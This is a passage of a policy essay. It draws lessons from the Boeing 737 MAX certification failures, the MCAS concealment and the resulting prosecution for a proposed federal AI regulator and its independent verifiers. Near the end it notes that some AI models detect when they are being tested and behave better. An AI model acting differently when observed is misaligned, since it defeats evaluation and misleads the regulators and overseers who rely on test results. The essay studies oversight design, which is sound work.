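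Originally, the FAA appointed many of these people itself, and they reported directly to its engineers even though manufacturers paid them. In 2005, it introduced a system that let a company run its own certification unit and choose the members. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people when it was certifying the 737 MAX, while the FAA office that supervised it had about 45. By late 2016, the FAA had handed nearly nine in ten of the aircraft's certification plans to Boeing's unit.

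The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air.

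Boeing wanted the MAX to need as little new pilot training as possible. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots had to train in a simulator. In March 2016, one of Boeing's senior pilots asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (September 2020) that Boeing had withheld important information. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Four members of Boeing's certification unit knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that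 any of them had told the FAA.

The committee also found that in 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system. They feared that calling it new would lead to more certification work and training. A member of the certification unit, who was supposed to represent the FAA's interests, approved the idea.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found a problem within the FAA. The agency's flight-test staff knew in 2016 that MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the experts responsible for pilot training told investigators that they hadn't known. Boeing hadn't submitted documents explaining the change.

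On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing hadn't disclosed MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to respond to the tail's unexpected movement, and Boeing began work on a fix.

In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the fix to arrive in time and pilots to cope until then. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

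### The prosecution

The Justice Department started a criminal investigation after the first crash. In February 2019, Boeing gave it internal messages in which Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the MAX, wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He had just discovered that MCAS could operate at low speeds. Boeing didn't give these messages to the FAA until October, so for about eight months the prosecutors had evidence that the regulator lacked. The MAX was still carrying passengers for the first few weeks of that period.

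In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need, about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The prosecutors didn't charge Boeing with designing an unsafe aircraft or with causing the deaths. They agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Judge Reed O'Connor later wrote that Boeing's crime might properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in American history.

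| | January 2021 agreement | July 2024 plea, rejected by the judge | May 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for Boeing | Charge deferred for three years | Guilty plea | Charge dismissed |
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | Judge to decide | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| Required spending on safety and compliance | No fixed amount | $455 million | $455 million |
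| Outside supervision | None | Independent monitor | Consultant hired by Boeing |

The 2021 fine equalled what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, so by Shavell's reasoning it was too small to deter a company with any chance of escaping punishment. Most of the $2.5 billion total went to airlines, many of which could have demanded compensation for the grounding anyway.

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, more than 80 times what it had saved on training. The company would surely have chosen the training if it had expected this. The prospect of large losses can't deter managers from a mistake they don't think they are making, which is one reason to want a regulator with enough knowledge to challenge them.

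In March 2022, a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person the department charged over the deception. His lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change to MCAS.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the deferral period ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, though nobody died. In May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December O'Connor rejected the deal. He objected to a clause about diversity in choosing the monitor and to the court's small role in supervising Boeing.

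The Justice Department then gave up the case in return for the 2025 agreement. O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, just over seven years after the first crash. He didn't think the dismissal was in the public interest but concluded that he had no authority to refuse it.

Prosecutors obtained Boeing's admission, money for the families and a public account of the deception. But even the charge depended on the regulator, because Boeing could be charged with deceiving the FAA's experts only if the FAA had experts who made decisions. Prosecutors were also poorly placed to supervise a factory. The 2021 agreement let Boeing report on its own progress, and prosecutors declared a breach only after the panel had blown out.

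The FAA responded to the blowout within weeks by limiting Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. A prosecutor would have needed a court order or Boeing's agreement to impose the same limit.

### Captured or outnumbered?

The Boeing case is evidence of regulatory capture. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. One dispute was over how well the MAX protected its rudder cables from debris if an engine broke apart, and at least six FAA specialists disagreed with the managers' decision. Boeing had also supported a law that encouraged more delegation, which Congress passed three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

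Members of Boeing's certification unit faced more direct pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8* (2021) concluded that Boeing's arrangements didn't ensure that these employees were independent enough.

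But capture doesn't easily explain aviation's safety record. From February 2009 to January 2025, no large American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that a passenger's risk of death worldwide was about one in 13.7 million per flight between 2018 and 2022, even with the Ethiopian crash included, compared with about one in 350,000 around 1970. Airlines, pilots, other countries' regulators and independent accident investigators contributed to this improvement along with the FAA. Still, a 40-fold improvement would be unlikely under a regulator that generally did what manufacturers wanted.

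Defenders of the FAA blame too much delegation and too few staff, rather than sympathy for Boeing. This explains much of what went wrong with MCAS. Even an official with no sympathy for Boeing would have approved the short training course if the company had hidden the facts that made it dangerous. The inspector general found that FAA engineers struggled to divide their time between certifying aircraft and supervising Boeing's unit, and that the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

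The two explanations overlap, because officials who delegate most of their work have fewer chances to test designs themselves and gradually become less able to recognise a bad answer from the company. The dispute over the rudder cables is better evidence of capture than MCAS, because there the FAA's engineers knew about the danger and their managers still sided with Boeing.

In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation and do all the certification work itself. At that cost per employee, the $100 million proposed for CAISI would pay for about 550 people, and fewer in practice, since AI experts are expensive and CAISI has other duties. In December 2020 Congress chose a cheaper remedy for aviation, giving the FAA more control over who joins a company's certification unit and making it illegal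 for managers to interfere with the unit's work.

The FRONTIER Act avoids the worst feature of Boeing's arrangement because IVOs would be separate organisations, which the Under Secretary could license only after finding them independent of the AI industry. A developer could still withhold a test result from an IVO, as Boeing withheld the ten-second test from the FAA. If CAISI relied on the IVO for information, it would miss the result too, so it would need to repeat some of the IVOs' tests itself and talk to developers' engineers.

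The bill would require a new assessment of catastrophic risk for any "substantial modification" of a model. The Under Secretary would define the term, but each developer would use its own process to decide whether a particular change qualified. Boeing's 2016 revision of MCAS shows the weakness of this approach, because the change was substantial and the people who knew how large it was had good commercial reasons to call it small. Developers should have to report every change that expands what a model can do without human approval, and the regulator should decide which ones are substantial.

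Trahan's office argues that joint enforcement would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". The Boeing 737 MAX supports this argument, since the Chinese and European regulators grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. State attorneys general could provide a similar check on a federal AI regulator, but only if they received the same evidence as the regulator. In the Boeing case, the regulator and the prosecutors didn't have the same documents, even though both worked for the federal government.

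### How aircraft differ from AI models

Aviation engineers largely agree on what counts as safe. For large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate that rate from the failure rates of individual parts. Boeing got its assessment of MCAS wrong mainly because it made poor assumptions about pilots, and investigators could compare those assumptions with an accepted standard.

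No such standard exists for frontier models. The test under the FRONTIER Act would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could examine the same model, agree on every test result and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected more benefit from the model's medical discoveries. An AI regulator modelled on the FAA would have to create much of the engineering discipline that the FAA was able to adopt.

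AI models also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in 2012 and received approval in 2017. A frontier developer may release several models in one year and revise each after release. Even if certification took only six months, a company might have a successor ready before the regulator finished. The regulator would therefore have to approve a developer's methods for testing and monitoring a whole series of models, and check only some models individually. The FAA does something similar when it approves a factory's production system instead of taking every finished aircraft apart.

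AI is easier to test than aircraft in some ways. An IVO can run thousands of copies of a model overnight, whereas flight tests need an expensive aircraft and a crew. But some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave better, which an aircraft can't do. Engineers also know roughly which speeds, temperatures and loads an airliner will meet, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose model to do, or everything an agent might do if it reached the internet.

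Much of aviation's safety came from studying accidents. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the FAA and can criticise it, recover the flight recorders, reconstruct what happened and publish their conclusions. Manufacturers then change their designs. AI developers' logs could serve as flight recorders if developers keep them and let outsiders read them. For the worst dangers that Amodei describes, though, the regulator would have to learn from near misses, because the first accident could kill far more people than any plane crash.
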